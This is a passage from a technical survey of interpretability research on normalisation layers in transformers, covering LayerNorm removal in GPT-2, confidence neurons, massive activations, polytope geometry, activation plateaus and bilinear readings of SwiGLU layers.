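In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual vector is several times longer than the others. Most of the growth comes from the attention layer in block 3, which raises the vector's length from about 500 to 3,600. LayerNorm removes this difference from the inputs to later layers by rescaling every vector to the same size. If it scaled every vector by the same constant instead, the first token's vector would enter those layers several times too large. In the model without LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues saw a similar change in runs without the auxiliary loss, so that loss isn't the only cause.

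Most attention sinks at the first token don't depend on that token's vector being very long. Without LayerNorm, the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

### Confidence neurons

The clearest evidence that trained models use the division comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues call them entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), and Baroni and colleagues also call them confidence neurons. Their large output weights suggest that they matter, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Their outputs therefore have almost no direct effect on which token gets the highest logit.

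These neurons affect the logits through LayerNorm's scale. Adding a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores makes the final residual vector longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number and the gaps between the logits shrink. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the residual vector and just as long, the scale rises by 41%. The logits become 1.41, 0.71 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, so the model ranks the tokens in the same order but is less confident.

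Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's total effect on the output with its direct effect, and attributed the difference to the scale. In GPT-2 Small, the scale accounted for the largest share of the effect in the neurons that wrote most strongly into the ignored directions. They found a similar group of neurons in the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm rather than GPT-2's LayerNorm.

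If the explanation is right, these neurons should stop working when the scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on all logits, and found the same top three in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. They then mean-ablated each neuron, replacing its activation with its average over the data. Ablating any of the three raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was weaker in the control than in the original, so the further training had already weakened the mechanism.

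Ablating all three neurons together in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. This is expected of neurons that adjust confidence without changing the ranking of tokens. The small change in loss also shows that the adjustment contributes little to average performance. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons shifted confidence in a different direction than in the smaller models.

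The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first number as 0.0019, but the interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

The loss of the confidence neurons, or even of LayerNorm, does not explain all of this. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm. The control, which still has LayerNorm, was the most confident of the three, so further training alone can make a model more confident. The calibration error in XL was 0.022 for both models with LayerNorm and 0.025 without it, a much smaller difference than in Medium. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three confidence neurons in the control gave it the same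 entropy as the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, so something else accounts for that part of the damage.

### Can researchers ignore the nonlinearity?

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Conjecture argued in a blog post they cite that interpretability researchers should study the nonlinearity itself, since small networks can compute with it as their only nonlinearity.

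The removal experiments are good evidence against a strong version of Conjecture's view. If GPT-2 depended on folding its data at many layers, a model without that ability would probably need a lot of retraining, but a few hundred steps were enough. The documented uses of the scale are also simpler than folding. Confidence neurons shrink all the logits together, and the bound on the final vector prevents runaway errors. In both, one component changes the size of everything else, which Conjecture's description covers, but neither moves two distant parts of the data to the same place.

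But the conclusion goes further than the experiments, which show that a model close to GPT-2 can do without the nonlinearity, not that the original does. The original stops working when all its layers are given a constant scale. The auxiliary loss also trains the model to have similar scales at every position, which is partly why a constant approximates them well. The model also keeps its GELUs and attention softmax, which might have taken over some of what LayerNorm did.

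The original GPT-2 may fail under a constant scale because it computes something important with the scale, or simply because the first token then enters every layer several times too large. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because Heimersheim's procedure gave first tokens and end-of-text tokens their own constant until late in the training, and treating the first position separately helped at every layer. A useful experiment would be to freeze the scale of only the ordinary tokens in an unmodified model and measure the loss.

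Heimersheim takes the result as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. That seems right for broad questions about what GPT-2 computes. The result is less reassuring for measuring how much one head contributed to one logit in the original model, where direct logit attribution has a 49% error. The models without LayerNorm avoid this problem, and Baroni and colleagues suggest using them as stand-ins for the originals, but warn that the two have similar, not identical, internals.

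Transformers can be trained without normalisation, but that is a different question from whether trained models use its nonlinear part. Baroni and colleagues cite Dynamic Tanh, a 2025 proposal that replaces each normalisation with an S-shaped function of each coordinate, as support for their findings. That function is itself nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that a linear layer would be enough. Researchers have also trained very small models without any normalisation, including a four-layer language model from 2024 and the one-layer transformers that Smithline and Mascioli (2026) use in *Sparsity Moves Computation* to study arithmetic and counting. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalisation to work only at small scale, and they left removing it from more recent model families to future work.

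### Norm blindness

Under Pre-Norm, the length of the residual vector hardly affects the output of an attention or MLP layer, but it does affect how much that output changes the vector's direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update barely turns a long residual vector but can turn a short one a long way. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, a residual vector of length 100 turns by about 6 degrees, and one of length 10 turns by 45 degrees. A long residual vector can therefore weaken the effect of later layers even if their outputs stay the same.

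A constant scale removes this nonlinear effect of normalisation. A longer input vector then produces a larger layer output, so as the stream grows, the layer's influence no longer fades in the same way.

The paper proposes an architecture that stores the activation vector's length separately and makes each layer's contribution independent of it. The length then controls only how spread out the final probabilities are. Confidence neurons give length a similar role in existing models.

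Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call this property "LayerNorm blindness" and ask whether it explains a pattern in newer models. In five of the seven open model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each block tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring blocks averages about −0.2, while contributions from blocks further apart are mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. Because a block can't adjust its output to the length of the stream, it might add too much, and the next block would then remove some of it.

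Two findings are evidence against size correction as the full explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next block cancels some directions of the previous contribution almost completely and strengthens others, whereas correcting only for size would shrink the whole contribution evenly. The pattern also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises each layer's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. OLMo 2's layers read the stream without rescaling it, so their output can depend on the stream's length.

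GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern at all. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Neighbouring blocks in GPT-2 interact differently from those in most of the newer models, so a procedure that easily removes normalisation from GPT-2 may not work as easily on them.

### Very large activations

One would expect the division to matter most for vectors with massive activations, because a few huge coordinates can set the scale for the whole vector. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, four of size 100 and the rest of size 1. Its root mean square is 6.4. Setting the four large coordinates to zero lowers it to about 1, so every other coordinate of RMSNorm's output becomes 6.4 times larger. Zeroing them therefore removes whatever the next layer gets from the large coordinates and also amplifies the rest of the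 vector.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, ran a version of this experiment on models that alternate ordinary attention with linear attention. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The massive activations in these models grow just before each ordinary attention layer. They deleted the four largest coordinates of the first token at the input to each of these layers. Across six models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on tasks that require finding a fact in a long text. Deleting four random coordinates in two of the models had almost no effect on retrieval.

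To separate the two consequences of deletion, they froze the root mean square at its original value, which kept the remaining coordinates at their usual size. Substantial losses remained, so much of the damage comes from losing the large coordinates themselves rather than from the change in scale. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that normalisation leaves little besides these coordinates in such tokens. Replacing the coordinates with their average values instead of zero also lowered retrieval accuracy.

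The division still matters for these tokens because it scales entries that are hundreds of times the typical size down to a range that attention can use. GPT-2 without LayerNorm does not need this scaling because the first token's entries do not grow.

### Models that normalise a layer's output

Folding and freezing both assume that the normalisation comes before a layer. In OLMo 2 and OLMo-3 it comes after, so it changes the size of an attention head's output before that output reaches the residual stream. Measuring the head's contribution before this step therefore gives the wrong amount. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a sum of contributions from OLMo-3's heads came to 3.05 times the true total when measured before the normalisation, and 0.9999 times after including it. In Llama 3.1, which uses Pre-Norm, the ratio was 1.0008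 without this correction.

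## What shapes do ReLU and GELU layers cut out, and how does normalisation change them?

GPT-2 can learn to work without the division in LayerNorm with little loss in performance, so most of its nonlinear computation must happen in the attention softmax and the MLP neurons. A ReLU neuron cuts its input space in two with a flat boundary, and a layer of these neurons divides the space into regions where the layer's output is an affine function of its input. GELU blurs the boundaries. Putting RMSNorm or LayerNorm before the layer bends the boundaries into cones, and the output is no longer affine within a region.

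### Flat cuts and bent ones

For an input x, a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b outputs w·x + b when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The boundary, w·x + b = 0, is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The weights set its orientation, and a nonzero bias shifts it away from the origin.

Three ReLU neurons that switch on where x > 0, y > 0 and x + y > 1 respectively divide the plane into seven regions. The eighth on/off combination never occurs, because no point has two negative coordinates and a sum above 1. The layer is affine within each region. For example, it outputs (x, y, 0) in the triangle between the three lines, and (x, 0, x + y − 1) where x > 0, y < 0 and x + y > 1.

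A neuron in the second layer also makes a flat cut, but in the output of the first layer, so the cut bends when traced back to the input. For example, if a second-layer neuron switches on when ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) exceeds 1, its boundary runs up the vertical line x = 1 to the point (1, 0), goes diagonally to (0, 1), and continues left along y = 1. It bends where it meets the first-layer boundaries, y = 0 and x = 0.

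### Folding and region counts

Two neurons that compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) fold a line at zero. Four neurons can fold both coordinates of a plane, which lays its four quadrants on top of each other. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) uses such folds to explain why depth helps. The next layer applies the same computation to all four quadrants, so a single boundary in that layer appears four times in the input.

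Three neurons can fold a line more tightly. The sum

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again as x goes from 0 to 3. A second layer can fold the result three times more, which gives nine straight pieces from six neurons. A single layer of six neurons can bend a line at most six times, so it makes at most seven pieces. With a third layer the comparison is 27 pieces against ten.

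For one layer the maximum is a classical result about how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut space into, which Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, applied to ReLU layers. With k inputs the maximum is

R(n, k) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Montúfar and colleagues prove that L layers of n neurons, with suitable weights, can make at least

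⌊n/k⌋^(k(L−1)) · R(n, k)

regions. One layer of 20 neurons on two inputs makes at most 211. Two layers of ten can make at least 1,400. In an example with networks of these two sizes, the deeper one followed a curved boundary between two classes more closely.

The formula describes the best possible weights. Small changes to those weights don't destroy the regions, since each region has some volume, but training may never come near those weights. Montúfar and colleagues also looked for folds in a trained network. They took pairs of examples that activated a hidden neuron about equally and adjusted one until the activations matched exactly. This is weak evidence, because a neuron's activation is a single number and many inputs would share it even in a linear network. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead follows a straight line between two inputs and checks whether its image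 moves steadily away from the start or turns back, as it would at a fold.

### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed linear regions as a unit for interpreting networks. They saw problems with the usual units, neurons and directions in activation space. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles in the image classifier InceptionV1. Directions often have a clearer meaning, but scaling an activation can change how later layers process it, even though its direction stays the same. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

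Black and colleagues instead start from the on/off pattern of the neurons. For a stretch of layers, they write a 1 for every neuron above its threshold and a 0 for the rest, and call the string a spline code. Each code identifies one polytope, and all inputs in that polytope go through the same affine map. Crossing one boundary flips one digit, so neighbouring polytopes usually apply similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, and they derive three predictions from this.

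They predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions that each have one meaning. To test this, they clustered spline codes from GPT-2 Small, treating each GELU neuron as either on or off. Many clusters were easy to name, such as decimal points in numbers, spans of time, and references to figures and tables in scientific papers. But clustering the raw activations gave similar results, as one would expect if nearby points tend to mean similar things. Directions from a standard matrix factorisation of layer 4 were also largely consistent in meaning. The experiment shows that regions can have meanings, but it gives little reason to prefer them to directions.

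The evidence better supported the prediction that boundaries are denser between different kinds of input. One measure of this density is the number of digits that differ between two images' codes, divided by the distance between the images' activations. In InceptionV1, it was slightly but clearly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The gap grew towards the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

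They also predicted that scaling an activation changes the classifier's answer where the activation crosses many boundaries, which was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, but scaling activations up often changed the answer in places with few boundaries. Activations made of random noise showed the same dense shell around the origin, so the shell doesn't mark where real data lie.

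Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the gains from using regions outweigh the drawbacks. With directions, one can describe each feature separately and add up the descriptions. Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are exponentially many of them and nobody has a good way to break them into parts. Attention is also a problem because it multiplies together activations at different positions.

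### GELU's gradual boundaries

GELU has no threshold at which a neuron switches on. Black and colleagues adopt an extension of the theory in which a smooth neuron has a probability of being on, and its output is the average of its possible affine maps, weighted by probability. GELU fits this description because x·Φ(x) is the average of the maps "output x", with weight Φ(x), and "output 0", with weight 1 − Φ(x).

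| Input to the neuron | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "output x" | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| Slope of GELU | −0.012 | −0.083 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.012 |

A GELU neuron has a boundary zone, where its input lies between roughly −3 and 3. The zone is 6/|w| wide in x-space, so large weights make it thin. Below the zone the neuron's output is almost zero, and above it the output almost equals the input. Inside the zone the slope changes from point to point, so no single affine map describes the layer there.

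Researchers who want exact regions have to replace the activation function. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) approximates each smooth function with a small ReLU network and attaches a concept to each linear region. The approximation is guaranteed to preserve the model's answers only on a chosen dataset. The method is part of a theory that describes whole models as power diagrams, which a later section covers.

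*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) interprets MLP neurons as on/off switches that determine whether a token needs nonlinear processing. It cites an earlier finding that about half of the MLP computation can be made linear without increasing perplexity. If so, many of the boundaries in an MLP layer have little effect on the tokens that cross them.

### Normalisation turns planes into cones

In a Pre-Norm transformer, a neuron reads the normalised vector. With RMSNorm, and the gain folded into the weights, this vector is

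n(x) = √d · x/|x|

so the boundary is the set of x with w·n(x) + b = 0. If θ is the angle between x and w, then w·n(x) = √d · |w| · cos θ, and the boundary satisfies

cos θ = −b / (√d · |w|)

The boundary depends only on the angle θ between the input and w, so it is a cone around w with its tip at the origin. For d = 4, |w| = 1 and b = −1, cos θ is 1/2, so the angle is 60° and the neuron is on inside the cone. With a positive bias, the angle exceeds 90° and the neuron is off only in a cone around −w. If |b| is larger than √d·|w|, no angle satisfies the equation, so the neuron is always on or always off.

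Let w be (1, 0, 0, 0). Without normalisation, this neuron switches on where the first coordinate exceeds 1. With RMSNorm, the vector (0.5, 0, 0, 0) switches it on because it points in the same direction as w. The vector (3, 9, 9, 9) has a first coordinate six times as large but doesn't switch the neuron on, because its angle to w is 79°.

If b = 0, the angle is 90° and the cone is a flat hyperplane through the origin. RMSNorm divides x by a positive number, which can't change the sign of w·x, so it doesn't change which neurons without a bias are on.

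Cones look almost flat in high-dimensional space. The table shows the cone's angle and the share of random directions inside it for two biases.

| d | Angle, b = −\|w\| | Share inside | Angle, b = −2\|w\| | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.0° | 20% | 0° | 0% |
| 64 | 82.8° | 16% | 75.5° | 2% |
| 768 | 87.9° | 16% | 85.9° | 2% |

A cone of 87.9° still leaves out 84% of random directions, because nearly all of them lie within a few degrees of perpendicular to w. For the same reason, w·n(x) for a random direction approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation |w|. With GELU and no bias, almost every random vector therefore falls in the gradual zone between −3 and 3 when |w| = 1, but only about a quarter do when |w| = 10. Real activations aren't random, but the calculation shows that larger weights make GELU boundaries sharper after normalisation.

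With LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean comes first. The same derivation then applies to the centred vector Px and the centred weights Pw:

cos θ = −b / (√d · |Pw|)

where θ is now the angle between Px and Pw. For the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the length of Pw is 0.87 and the angle shrinks from 60° to 54.7°. The cone lies inside the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones direction. Adding the same number to every coordinate of x changes nothing, so the full boundary is that cone extended without limit in both all-ones directions. In three dimensions it consists of two flat half-planes that meet along the all-ones line, like the cut sides of a slice of cake.

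### Inside a region, the map is curved

Within one region, the set of active ReLU neurons is fixed, so the MLP layer computes An + c for some matrix A and vector c. Adding the residual stream back gives

x + MLP(n(x)) = x + √d · A x/|x| + c

The middle term depends on the length of x, so the sum is generally not affine. For example, let d = 2 and let a single neuron with no bias read the second coordinate and write to the first. The neuron is on at every point (1, y) with y positive, so these points all lie in one region. At these points the layer adds √2·y/√(1 + y²) to the first coordinate, which is not affine in y.

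| Input | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2.26, 2) | (2.34, 3) |

The layer maps the line to a curve, whereas an affine map would keep it straight. But along a ray from the origin, the layer adds the same vector at every point.

In a transformer, a spline code therefore identifies a set of active neurons but not an affine map from one point in the residual stream to a later one, because the effect of those neurons still varies with the length of the vector. Freezing the normalisation scale at a constant s turns the boundary into the flat plane w·x + s·b = 0 and makes the map inside each region affine, at least with ReLU. The plane and the cone agree for vectors whose own scale is s. For a vector with twice that scale, the plane gives the same result as a cone with half the bias.

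### Do region counts help?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) counts regions in a transformer small enough to study completely. The model has two layers, d = 64, 256 ReLU neurons in each MLP layer, and 104,448 parameters. It takes a sequence of three kinds of brackets and outputs, at each position, the current token, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. It uses RMSNorm and has no biases, so its cones are all flat and its on/off patterns are the same with or without RMSNorm's division.

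In a sample of 220,738 inputs, McCann found 67,313 different patterns in the first MLP layer and 145,834 in the second. Each pattern covers 3.3 inputs on average in the first layer and 1.5 in the second, so a list of the second layer's patterns is a poor summary of the inputs.

The counts also depend on the sample. They can't exceed the number of inputs, and when most patterns appear only once or twice, a larger sample will find more. The geometric limit is very high, since 256 hyperplanes through the origin of a 64-dimensional space can make about 10⁶¹ regions. *The Space Between* (2025) adds that common sampling methods often miss small regions.

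The count ruled out a simple explanation of the model but didn't provide a replacement. McCann had written a specification by hand that solved the task with 15 neurons, but the trained network used all 256 neurons in each layer. McCann describes the network as a "distributed quantisation" rather than a set of neurons with one job each, and the final specification keeps all the neurons.

Regions are more useful when the network is small and the question concerns one input. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use them to explain the decisions of small control networks in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their method finds the polytope around an input, adds the conditions under which the chosen action scores highest, and solves a series of linear programs to remove redundant conditions. The remaining inequalities explain the decision exactly. To explain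 why the network didn't choose another action, the method moves through neighbouring polytopes until it reaches one where the network would choose that action. This avoids listing every polytope, which Woods et al. consider infeasible for most networks because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns.

Region counts don't measure a transformer's capacity either. Softmax alone prevents a transformer from being piecewise linear. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks and Continuous Piecewise Linear Functions* (2026), a transformer of fixed size can approximate piecewise linear functions with any number of regions, given suitable weights.

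### Larger regions in trained models

Trained language models do seem to have regions, but much larger ones than polytopes. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually moved a GPT-2 activation towards another and found that the output barely changed at first. They called this flat stretch a plateau. They also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output more than moving in a random direction, but later added that much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

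Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran similar tests on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the residual vectors of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, replaced one with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two, and measured how far the final residual vector moved. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a steady rate.

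The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size, and untrained models didn't have them. There was typically one jump along the path between two dissimilar prompts, but hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last MLP layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign along it, so one stable region must contain many polytopes.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions follow differences in meaning, but the regions may partly separate tokens instead. In Qwen2-0.5B, the prompt pairs with the smoothest changes all ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. After a single layer, the vector at the last position still depends heavily on the last token. The paper also reports that Gemma models are an exception to the pattern, without explaining why.

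In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to MLP layers. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the outputs of the MLP layers removed the plateaus, while freezing those of the attention layers hardly changed them. Each layer between the interpolation and the measurement sharpened the jump a little. Plateaus were almost identical in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, so they don't require LayerNorm's division. LayerNorm might still contribute in the original model, because vectors are shorter near the jump and the same change rotates a shorter vector by a larger angle.

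They also looked for polytope boundaries by counting each GELU as on or off. The resulting codes changed faster per unit of distance at the jump than elsewhere on the path. The increase was moderate but appeared in most layers. This is the best link so far between polytopes and the larger regions in a language model. A single boundary changes little, but many boundaries close together in each of many layers can separate two regions.

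Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the work to Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the length of activations constant by moving them along circles centred on the origin. After passing a circle through several layers, they measured how far neighbouring points had spread apart. Real activations lay on arcs where the layers squeeze points together, and between one real activation and another was an arc where the layers spread points apart.

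Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones mostly shared a single stretch. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The regions therefore aren't just a product of the data's overall spread. In several of these experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the start-of-text token, which isolates the MLP layers but is unlike ordinary use.

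Regions of this size can help control a model. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins, and moving one token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. To steer from English to Chinese, the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each activation so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones.

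### Directions or regions?

Normalisation weakens the original case for polytopes. The cones contain whole rays, which fits the earlier argument that LayerNorm makes directions the right unit for GPT-2's MLP layers. In that argument, a direction has one meaning if a layer applies the same map to every vector along it, which is a weaker condition than representing one thing a person could name.

The objection to it was that other features in the same vector can interfere, and the cone explains how. With w = (1, 0, 0, 0), b = −1 and d = 4, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) turns the neuron on. Adding t to each of the other three coordinates turns it off once t exceeds 1, although the neuron gives those coordinates zero weight. Without normalisation, they would have no effect.

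The argument also applies to only one layer at a time. Adding the same layer output turns a short residual vector further than a long one (as discussed under norm blindness). Two vectors on the same ray can therefore point in different directions after the layer, and may fall in different regions of the next one.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that LayerNorm maps a feature's direction to a fixed direction, but this is a limited defence of directions because the feature's strength still depends on context. A feature with direction v and strength α comes out with direction γ ⊙ Pv and strength α/σ, where σ differs between contexts. A linear probe can still find the feature, but a neuron compares a sum of such strengths with a threshold, so the same feature at the same initial strength may switch the neuron on in one context and not in another.

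The theorem behind that paper applies to features that a model reads linearly, as the unembedding does. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the unembedding. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. Some random seeds produced a representation that the probe could read, so a model with a nonlinear readout can learn linear features but doesn't have to. MLP layers inside an ordinary transformer are also nonlinear readouts, and the paper lists features that act through nonlinear gating as a limit of its theory.

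Some recent methods combine the two units. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation towards a chosen direction at constant length and records the smallest angle at which the later layers respond strongly, which measures how far the plateau extends in that direction. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits many small clouds of points to a model's activations, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. For example, one region centres on genres, and its directions distinguish subgenres and kinds of media. The regions are fitted to data rather than derived from the neurons' boundaries, so they avoid the problem of counting polytopes. Gemma's regions mostly group activations by token, while Llama's mostly follow broader themes.

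## Can gated layers such as SwiGLU be described in the same way?

Folding describes gated layers better than it describes normalisation, but linear regions describe them worse. A gated neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input. The product of two numbers can be written exactly as a difference of two squares, and squaring folds the number line smoothly at zero. SwiGLU also applies a SiLU to one of the linear functions, which weakens the response when that function is negative but doesn't switch it off.

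### One neuron and its two readings

Let x be the normalised vector that enters the MLP layer. Each SwiGLU neuron has a gate direction g, an input direction u and an output direction w, and it adds

SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) · w

to the residual stream. The neuron's response, the number that multiplies w, depends only on the gate reading g·x and the input reading u·x. It is therefore a surface over a plane, however large d is.

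| | u·x = −3 | u·x = −1 | u·x = 1 | u·x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g·x = 3 | −8.57 | −2.86 | 2.86 | 8.57 |
| g·x = 1 | −2.19 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| g·x = −1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| g·x = −3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 |

When both readings are positive, the neuron adds its output direction, and its response grows roughly as the product of the two readings. When the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative, the neuron subtracts the output direction just as strongly. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its response is never negative.

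When the gate reading is negative, SiLU's output is small and negative, so the neuron subtracts a little of w if the input reading is positive and adds a little if the input reading is negative. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 at a gate reading of about −1.28 and rises towards zero as the reading becomes more negative.

The surface of a SwiGLU layer has no creases or linear regions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that layers gated by SiLU or GELU are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function can't be affine in one region unless it is affine everywhere.

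If ReLU replaces SiLU, the input space again divides into regions, but an open neuron computes a quadratic function within each one. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) uses this to explain why gated layers work so well, which the 2020 paper introducing SwiGLU attributed to "divine benevolence". On a piece of width h of a smooth curve, the best straight line has an error of about h² and the best parabola about h³. The error of an ordinary MLP with n parameters therefore falls as 1/n², and that of a gated layer as 1/n³.

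Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, give a different reason, that gates speed up training. They prove this for very wide two-layer networks with random inputs. In their experiments, which included GPT-2, gated and ungated models with the same training loss had similar gaps between training and test loss.

### A product is the difference of two folds

Without the SiLU, the neuron is bilinear and its response is just (g·x)(u·x). Expanding two squares gives

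((g + u)·x)² = (g·x)² + 2(g·x)(u·x) + (u·x)²

((g − u)·x)² = (g·x)² − 2(g·x)(u·x) + (u·x)²

and subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves 4(g·x)(u·x). Therefore

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼ [ ((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)² ]

For readings of 3 and 2, the sum is 5 and the difference is 1, so the right side is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, which is 3 × 2.

Squaring sends t and −t to the same value, so it folds the number line at zero as the absolute value does, but with a rounded crease. A bilinear neuron folds the data where its two readings sum to zero, separately folds the original data where the readings are equal, and subtracts the second result from the first. Plotted against the two readings, its response is a saddle that rises along one diagonal of the plane and falls along the other. Points with the same nonzero response lie on a hyperbola. For example, the pairs (3, 2), (6, 1) and (−3, −2) all give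 6. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

SiLU breaks that symmetry. Write a for the gate reading and b for the input reading. Then

SiLU(a) · b = ½ab + ½ · a · tanh(a/2) · b

The first term is half a bilinear neuron. The second contains a·tanh(a/2), which is close to |a| when a is large in either direction, so this term folds the gate reading at zero before multiplying. For a gate reading of 3 and an input reading of 2, the terms are 3 and 2.72, which add up to 5.72. If the gate reading is −3 instead, they are −3 and 2.72, which add up to −0.28. Two SwiGLU neurons with the same input direction but opposite gate and output directions make an exact bilinear neuron, since SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a.

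### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, extend the two squares from one neuron to a whole layer. They choose an output direction r, such as a token's row in the unembedding, and ask how far the layer moves its output along r. Neuron k contributes (wₖ·r)(gₖ·x)(uₖ·x). The sum over all neurons is xᵀQx, where

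Q = Σₖ (wₖ·r) · ½(gₖuₖᵀ + uₖgₖᵀ)

This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 and real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the layer's output along r is

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each term is a smooth fold along its own axis, upwards if λᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. For a single neuron whose g and u have equal length, the formula reduces to the two squares above. The terms can be found without input data. A layer needs at most d of them per output direction, however many neurons it has, whereas a ReLU layer can have exponentially many regions.

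In small image classifiers the eigenvectors were easy to recognise. For handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and the top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The eigenvectors were this clear only when Pearce and colleagues added noise to the training images. Without it, some eigenvectors gave weight to stray pixels at the edge, and the researchers used those to build, from the weights alone, image masks that made the model misclassify digits.

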